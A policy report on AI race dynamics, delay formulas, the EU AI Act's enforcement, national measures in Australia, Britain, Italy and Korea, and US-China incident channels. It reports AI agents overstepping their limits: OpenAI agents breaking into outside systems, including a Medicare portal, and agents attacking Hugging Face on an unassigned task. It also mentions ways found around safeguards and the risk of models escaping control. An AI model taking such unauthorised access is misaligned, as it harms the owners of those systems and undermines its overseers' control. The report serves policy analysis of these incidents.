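Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a law that binds only the leader, but its effect can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the law requires the leader to choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.4, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 without the law, for a 20% risk of disaster. Under the law, the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.6, so the risk rises to about 40%. With a lead of only 0.2, the leader would have chosen 0.4, for a 60% risk. The follower can now win at just below 0.8, so the risk falls to about 20%. The law can therefore make the leader lose the race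 and still reduce the danger, if the follower takes every precaution it can take and still win.

The model makes strong simplifications. It has a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during ordinary tests. All teams feel the same enmity. Each team's capability is independent of the others', so nobody can learn from the leader or copy its work. The warning about information applies to capabilities and does not justify keeping accidents or safety methods secret, because the model includes neither.

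Later work has qualified some of these results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals take more risks when they learn that they are close and fewer when they learn that they are far apart. Trager, Emery-Xu and colleagues have also modelled what happens when research makes safety cheaper. A developer can use the saving for more precautions or build a more powerful system and accept as much risk as before. Cheaper safety methods may therefore need to come with a rule about how much risk is acceptable.

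A more recent model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has two players, a leader and a follower. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes its four main quantities: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but distrust each other. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to speed up. The follower stops doing this if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. This suggests that evidence of danger could do more than export controls to make a unilateral pause workable, at least if the follower believes it.

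### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The second premise treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. But ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind resistance. On this view, if American developers slow down, Chinese developers get less help.

Distillation is the clearest case, because it lets a follower skip much of the leader's trial and error. Reinforcement learning and related methods, which consist largely of trial and error, now take up more than half of US developers' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In an experiment cited by Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation also uses American computers to produce the training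 data, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out, so Chinese developers can keep their own scarce chips for other work.

The Institute for Progress estimates that US computing power should give American developers a 13-month lead over Chinese developers, but that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Both figures are estimates, not direct measurements, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind the Institute's figure scarce.

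Followers also benefit because the practice tasks and specialised data that developers buy for training are often much cheaper a few months later. Knowledge spreads too, as researchers change jobs, talk to each other and rebuild what they have read about. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Simply knowing that something works can persuade other developers to work on it.

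In *America First*, mtslive suggests that this dependence may be enough for a slowdown in the United States to slow the whole field, but admits that the idea is speculative. It would help to know what share of each Chinese release comes from US models, but nobody has a good measure.

Chinese developers also make independent advances. Chan told Congress that Moonshot had developed a design that handles very long texts with much less computing power. The founder of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap with it and would make it hard to overtake, though another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If more Chinese companies adopt his view, a US slowdown will affect them less.

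The effect also depends on what US developers delay. If they hold back a finished model for testing but use it in their own research, Chinese developers lose access to its answers while American work continues. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer waits before release to preserve the real gap between US and Chinese developers, and perhaps widen it. A rule requiring these waits would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not prevent accidents during internal tests.

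### Would AI business move to places with weaker rules?

The United States could also lose ground if customers, researchers or investment moved abroad to avoid its rules, an effect called regulatory leakage. Economists have better measurements of leakage in climate policy, where they divide the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home. If a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes but raises emissions elsewhere by 14 tonnes, leakage is 14%.

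In the economic models reviewed by Branger and Quirion (2014), carbon policies without a charge on imports led to leakage of 5% to 25%, meaning that higher emissions abroad offset that share of the cuts at home. Studies of actual carbon prices have often found less. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage from the European Union's carbon market, though carbon prices were low for much of the period and many factories received free permits. The evidence is encouraging for modest rules that give exposed companies some protection, but less informative about severe ones.

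A business may need only hours to switch from Claude to a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. A frontier developer is much harder to move abroad, because it needs large numbers of chips and highly specialised staff. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to Qian, and leading Chinese developers pay researchers only about an eighth as much as US ones do. Moving abroad would also not exempt a developer from California's law.

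ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost US developers revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Customers might keep using an older US model or buy nothing. Even a small shift could help Chinese developers. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. If 5% of the two US companies' revenue moved to them, their own revenue would rise by half. The real gain would be smaller because Chinese companies charge less for the same work.

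More hopefully, climate rules can also cut emissions abroad, because they can lead companies to invent cleaner technology that other countries adopt. If Chinese developers depend on US models, slower American progress could similarly slow progress in China.

### How much delay the lead allows

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Suppose the United States leads by L months and a safety rule delays its developers by d months. Followers who depend on US outputs also slow down, by a share f of that delay. The new lead is:

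L − (1 − f)d

With a lead of six months and a delay of three months, the new lead is three months if f is 0 and 4.5 months if f is 0.5. The table gives more examples for a six-month lead. All the figures are illustrative, and a negative number means the follower has overtaken the leader.

| Delay in months | New lead if f = 0 | New lead if f = 0.5 | New lead if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
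| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | −3 | 1.5 | 6 |

The race argument usually relies on the assumption that f is 0. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same assumption in a passage from his September essay that Qian quotes, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than the length of their lead. The evidence on distillation suggests a higher value, but f probably falls as a delay gets longer. ChinaTalk gives an example in which following the United States is worth about six months of progress to China. Chinese developers would then lose about as much as US ones during the first six months of a delay. After that, they would have little left to copy and would advance at their own pace. On this reasoning, a nine-month delay would reduce a six-month lead to three months.

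Efforts to protect the lead would change both numbers. If US companies prevented all copying, their lead might in time grow to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates, but Chinese developers would no longer slow down when US companies did. A three-month delay would leave a lead of ten months with L at 13 and f at 0, compared with five months with L at 6.5 and f at 0.5. Better security would therefore still allow a longer delay, but the United States cannot count on having both a much larger lead and a rival that depends heavily on copying.

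The formula also treats L as known. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that published gaps measure how long ago US models could do what Chinese models can do now. A decision about delay depends more on how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's US level, which has to be forecast. New limits on chips could make that time longer than the published gap, and a theft of model weights could make it much shorter.

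Even if a government knew the exact size of the US lead, it would still have to decide how much of it to use for a delay. It should compare the risks month by month, extend the delay as long as another month removes more risk at home than it adds from abroad, and stop when the two are equal.

Suppose the first month of extra testing removes 8 points of domestic risk on some scale. The second removes 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1, because testers find the worst problems first. Suppose also that each month of lost lead adds 3 points of foreign risk. If Chinese developers don't slow down at all, the third month adds more risk than it removes, so the best delay is two months. If f is 0.5, each month of delay reduces the lead by only half a month and adds 1.5 points, so the third month becomes worthwhile and the best delay is three months.

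Nobody can measure these risks so precisely, but the rule is still enough to reject two common arguments. One is that any delay is a mistake because "every month counts", but a month's delay may remove more risk than it adds. The other is that a large lead is enough to justify a delay, which is wrong if the developers have no useful safety work to do with the time.

### Who would use a lead for safety?

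In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of deception or loss of control that researchers needed to study. He says researchers now have useful work to do, and gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because developers use it to build the next generation of AI. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a task that nobody had given them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

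Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with China. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to check that they have, but he does not want to halt training or technical progress.

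The essay says "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The current lead is too short to allow that much delay if China doesn't slow down. Even if f were 0.5, a 12-month delay would use up a six-month lead. This helps explain why Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic has argued that such measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But building that lead would take time, and Amodei says the danger may arrive within a year.

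In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning the idea into law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human control. Amodei still considers a complete pause undesirable and impossible, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That competitor could be American, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models that score between Anthropic's best and the best Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware. If a single US company paused, another would therefore overtake it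 long before a Chinese company caught up.

The US companies share a lead over China, but any one of them that slowed down alone would risk falling behind the others. A rule that bound all of them would let them take more time without that risk, which is an important weakness in the race argument. Voluntary agreements could achieve some of this, but competition law may prohibit companies from jointly limiting what they develop. Amodei therefore wants an exemption for such agreements, according to The New Indian Express.

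The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests that regulators first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for acting on them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications of its existing models. The company would not have to slow down before the danger appeared, and it could still earn money afterwards.

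The administration has shown little interest in giving up any of the US lead. Its AI plan is called "Winning the Race". After Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express points out that in the Leuven model, such beliefs leave the least room for any agreement because they make the prize as large as possible. The administration has been less consistent in practice, since it delays closed models for voluntary testing and its September accord with six companies includes outside auditors.

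Critics of Amodei disagree about whether his plan goes too far or not far enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition encourages developers to take risks, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to go public. A slowdown might suit the company already ahead. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the most powerful systems safe. If that is right, Anthropic's attempt to lead the field and set a good example mainly speeds up the field.

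Qian objects that no lead ever seems large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer. She found that they kept adding reasons for concern, such as China's engineers and its stores of data. If the required lead keeps growing, officials can always postpone safety rules.

What would count as winning the race is just as unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities a US lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it needs to last. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military dominance without the factories, energy and alliances to use it. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these unimportant, he sees no reason to assume that the US government would still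 control it.

The value of a lead is clearer for some abilities than for others. In cyber defence, each extra month lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a new ability spreads. For Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks, that buffer may have lasted only five months. A three-month delay in releasing the next such US model would therefore shorten the buffer considerably if Z.ai kept to its schedule, but much less if Z.ai needed that model's answers to catch up.

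## How do other countries protect themselves from US and Chinese AI?

Most governments have no say in how fast frontier AI advances, because the leading developers are American or Chinese. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that even most of the best open-weight models come from companies outside the UK's legal reach. But these governments do control access to their own markets, and the European Union has used that power the most.

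### Who the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as placed on the market if the company sells online access to it or publishes its weights on a public download site. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Act also covers AI systems from outside the EU if organisations in the EU use their output.

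A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the model's documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The developer's other duties depend on how it releases the model and how much computing power it used for training.

| Duty | Closed model, up to 10²⁵ operations | Open model, up to 10²⁵ operations | Any model above 10²⁵ operations |
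|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write technical documents for regulators and business customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply the stricter duties for such models to one below the threshold if its abilities justify them. This helps the Commission cover models that took less computing to train because their developers used distillation.

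The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers Chinese models that US laws don't. If the earlier estimate of 90 billion parameters per token is right, Kimi K3 would cross the EU threshold with about 18.5 trillion tokens of training data. It probably has, since that is only a fifth more data than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

The easier terms for open models apply only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model freely. Kimi K3's licence puts extra conditions on some businesses, so the model might not qualify even if it were below the threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

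### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also order a developer to take a model off the market.

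The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine (*Help Net Security's How to report an AI Act violation in the EU (2026)*).

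The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. A request does not mean that the company has broken the law.

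In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to produce documents, so it is unclear how free the recipients were to refuse. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

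The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". A new tool may help by letting engineers and contractors, including those in San Francisco, anonymously report problems that European officials would not otherwise see.

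### A developer with no EU office

Suppose Moonshot has no office in the EU, trains its next flagship model, Kimi K4, using more than 10²⁵ operations, and publishes the weights. The EU's AI Act would apply from the day Europeans could download the model, unless Moonshot's licence clearly excluded the EU. In that case, under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that built Kimi K4 into a product would take on the developer's duties.

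If Moonshot did not exclude the EU, EU law would require it to appoint a representative there. The AI Office could download the weights and test them without Moonshot's help. It could then order Moonshot to reduce the risks or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing.

The EU would find the fine as hard to collect as California would, unless Moonshot had money in Europe, such as payments from European customers. If the EU ordered Kimi K4 withdrawn, many European banks and hospitals would stop using it, because they have their own lawyers and regulators, but criminals would ignore the order.

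The Act therefore has the most power over developers with large European sales, who are mostly American. But even they may escape it when they test a model they have not put on the EU market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, while the Commission says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. It is unclear how the AI Office would treat an accident involving a model the developer never released, the kind of case Australia faced in June.

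### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the case using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

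OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

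| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI's email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| From then until the public knew | September 19 to 23 | 4 |

More than half of the 96 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI then took 29 days to report it. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have cut those 29 days to three, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner. Stricter monitoring during tests could have done that. The Australian government caused the rest of the delay, partly because it took five days to confirm the flaw and its agencies were then slow to inform each other.

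At the parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites and that the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents.

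Australia had little power to compel OpenAI to act while it dealt with the breach. It could repair its own portal, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out what the agent had done. Officials arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for five days later. The security chief of Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without the agency's agreement, so the government had to negotiate even the timing of public disclosure.

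### What Australia now proposes

Albanese signalled in July that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. His government announced the conditions on November 10. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish a safety plan, allow independent evaluation and report incidents "rapidly". A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has not yet defined a frontier developer or an incident, set a reporting deadline or said how large the penalties would be.

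These conditions seem to apply to the company as well as to the products it sells in Australia. If the final law keeps that approach, Australia could penalise a developer with Australian customers for carelessly testing a model in California, even if the developer never released it. This would partly close the gap left by the EU Act, but it would not cover developers with no business in Australia.

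In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving Australian security agencies early access to models trained in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report suggests that developers training elsewhere could meet the requirement through evaluations by other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia would then rely on foreign inspectors to check foreign companies, but few countries could afford to send their own inspectors to every developer.

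The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's own incident report to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. This protection would encourage early reports, but it could also make a penalty very unlikely in a case like the Medicare breach, which the government learned about from the company.

### Lighter approaches in Italy, Britain and South Korea

Italy used an existing privacy law against DeepSeek. In January 2025, soon after its chatbot became popular, the Italian data-protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still reach the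 service through its website.

The order probably reduced the amount of Italian data going to China, but it had no effect on people who ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines. DeepSeek had claimed to be outside Italian law, but a year later it gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers may be false.

The British government relies on developers to voluntarily let UK AISI test their models. This arrangement has produced some improvements. In 2025, for example, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI used them to strengthen its products. In July 2026, a minister told parliament that the institute already received recent leading models before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

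Two months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would deny UK AISI access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, and the institute had no legal power to require it. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the parliamentary committee now wants a law that guarantees access to models, and a separate regulator that can pause dangerous training and stop a release. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international safety standards but was still asking companies to cooperate.

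A legal right to test models could still damage UK AISI's current cooperation with developers. They share technical details and staff time that a law might not secure, and a company that resented the rules could release its models in Britain later or not at all. But the September reports weaken the case for relying on goodwill, because access failed when the companies had new models to test.

South Korea has used both its privacy regulator and a general AI law. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there after the regulator raised concerns. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The app returned in April with a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training.

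Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if, for example, they have more than a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine for failing to do so is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law gives officials a local contact, but the fine would hardly matter to a frontier developer. Neither the contact nor the fine could stop the attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model against Korean banks in the autumn.

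### Dependence on a foreign supplier

Losing access to a foreign model can also harm a country. On June 12, Anthropic's customers abroad lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the company disabled them after an unpublished letter from the US Commerce Department. Within days, President Macron warned at the G7 about America's power to "turn off the switch". The practical damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks and customers could use other models in the meantime. But the letter applied equally to a French hospital and a Chinese spy, and neither France nor the hospital had any chance to object beforehand.

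When Mythos 5 partially returned, the US government first approved it only for US organisations. Organisations in allied countries face the same hackers but had to protect their networks without it.

Dependence on foreign AI also makes a country's rules for AI harder to enforce. The EU's strongest sanction is to exclude a model from its market, but this becomes harder to do as more European hospitals and companies rely on that model. Developers know this and may take the threat less seriously. Reducing dependence would therefore make a country's safety rules more credible and protect it from being cut off.

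The cheapest protection is a second supplier, but if both suppliers are American, one US order could stop them both. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this risk because no government can switch it off. The best open-weight models trail the US frontier by some months but may be good enough for an emergency. They are also Chinese, so relying on them exchanges one foreign risk for another. Australia's parliamentary committee nevertheless recommends supporting local work to adapt open models, after hearing evidence that even close allies' export controls can interrupt access.

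Countries can also build more of their own computing power. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators to pay for public computing. These computers would probably still use American chips, so the country would depend on Washington for new ones, but chips already installed would be harder to cut off than an online service. Few countries could afford to train a frontier model on their own, but running an existing one costs much less.

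### Does Europe set rules for the world?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often follow EU rules everywhere instead of making a separate European product. If this happened with AI, EU rules would protect people in countries that have little power over developers.

A company applies the European rules everywhere if doing so adds less cost than keeping a separate European version. It stays out of Europe if its profit from European sales, before the cost of the rules, is less than the basic cost of complying plus the smaller of those two extra costs.

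Suppose an AI company would earn $100 million in Europe before the cost of following European rules. Following the rules in Europe costs $20 million, and following them everywhere else costs another $10 million. Making a separate version for Europe would instead add $50 million. The company follows the rules worldwide, because this costs $30 million in total, while a separate version would cost $70 million. If the added cost of a separate version fell to $5 million, the company would make one, because the total would be $25 million. If its European earnings fell to $20 million, it would leave Europe, because complying would cost more than it earned there.

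The cost of offering a separate version in Europe is very high for rules on training, because a separate European model might need its own training run. It is low for a privacy form or label that the company can show only to Europeans. The Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, should therefore be strongest for safety tests and security, and weakest for features of the finished product.

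OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on safety and security. They do not keep a separate safety plan for European models, which fits the theory. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety plans in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the EU partly turned existing practice into a duty. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act, since signing is only one way to show that it complies.

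In 2023, pressure from Italy led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. The country's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. When ChatGPT returned, it had an age check for Italians, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data, and a setting that let users worldwide keep their chats out of training. OpenAI may have planned the worldwide setting anyway.

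Companies have often responded by delaying European releases instead.

| Product | First public release | EU release | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

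These products all reached Europe before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so the delays are better evidence of the effects of privacy law and other EU rules than of the Act's effects. Companies may also have waited for commercial reasons. Still, the table shows that they can treat Europe separately when the obstacle concerns a product rather than the training of its underlying model.

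Delaying a model's release in Europe can protect Europeans if the developer uses the time to fix problems, or if users elsewhere discover them first. It does not protect Europeans from attackers who use a model that is already available abroad. Meta's licences for Llama 4 and some earlier open-weight models excluded companies based in the EU. The exclusion kept law-abiding European businesses from using the models but did not stop criminals from using them.

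European rules can also spread when other governments copy them. South Korea's requirement for a local representative resembles the EU's, and Australia's proposed duties on evaluation and incident reports are close to those in the EU Act. When several markets have similar rules, a developer that leaves to avoid them gives up more revenue. This could lead a company like OpenAI to follow a European rule worldwide. Losing those markets would matter less to Moonshot, which can give its weights away without earning anything there.

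## What can agreements between governments add?

No US law required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Australian law offered no way to prevent the test. A government in Australia's position needs help from the government that has authority over the developer. The table matches the main gaps in national law with agreements that could fill them.

| What a state cannot do alone | Agreement that could help | Position in early December 2026 |
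|---|---|---|
| Learn quickly of an accident at a foreign developer | Warning channel | The US and China agreed on one in September but have not published its details |
| Examine a foreign model before release | Shared testing | The UK and US test some models together |
| Tighten its rules without worrying that others will not | Common standards | Voluntary pledges only |
| Press another state to enforce its rules | Trade conditions | A proposal |
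| Slow all the leading developers at once | Binding limits with inspections | Several proposals |

The agreements lower in the table could achieve more, but governments would have to reveal more about their developers and give up more freedom of action.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

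| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is probably harmless, unless one side later argues that an accident with a weaker model falls outside the channel.

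Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that an alert would probably follow if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An accident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the agent shut nothing down and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

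The two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Triolo thinks that each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel may therefore need two levels, so engineers can handle ordinary break-ins without involving a president.

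Triolo also says that both governments first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, since a government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and it is unclear whether China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

US companies have promised to improve their monitoring. On December 3, administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to announce a process for controls that keep models out of other people's systems. These steps might help a company notice an accident sooner, but they don't oblige the company to report it.

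### What happened in November

Chinese negotiators wanted to settle many of these details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天. The post lists which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government stays silent. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying that California could begin cooperating with China while Washington moves more slowly. California already receives incident reports from its developers, so it would have something to share, but it has no authority over US foreign policy.

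Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly afterwards.

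The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. NPR reports that he gave no details about what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Also on November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also says that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.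 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The separate AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

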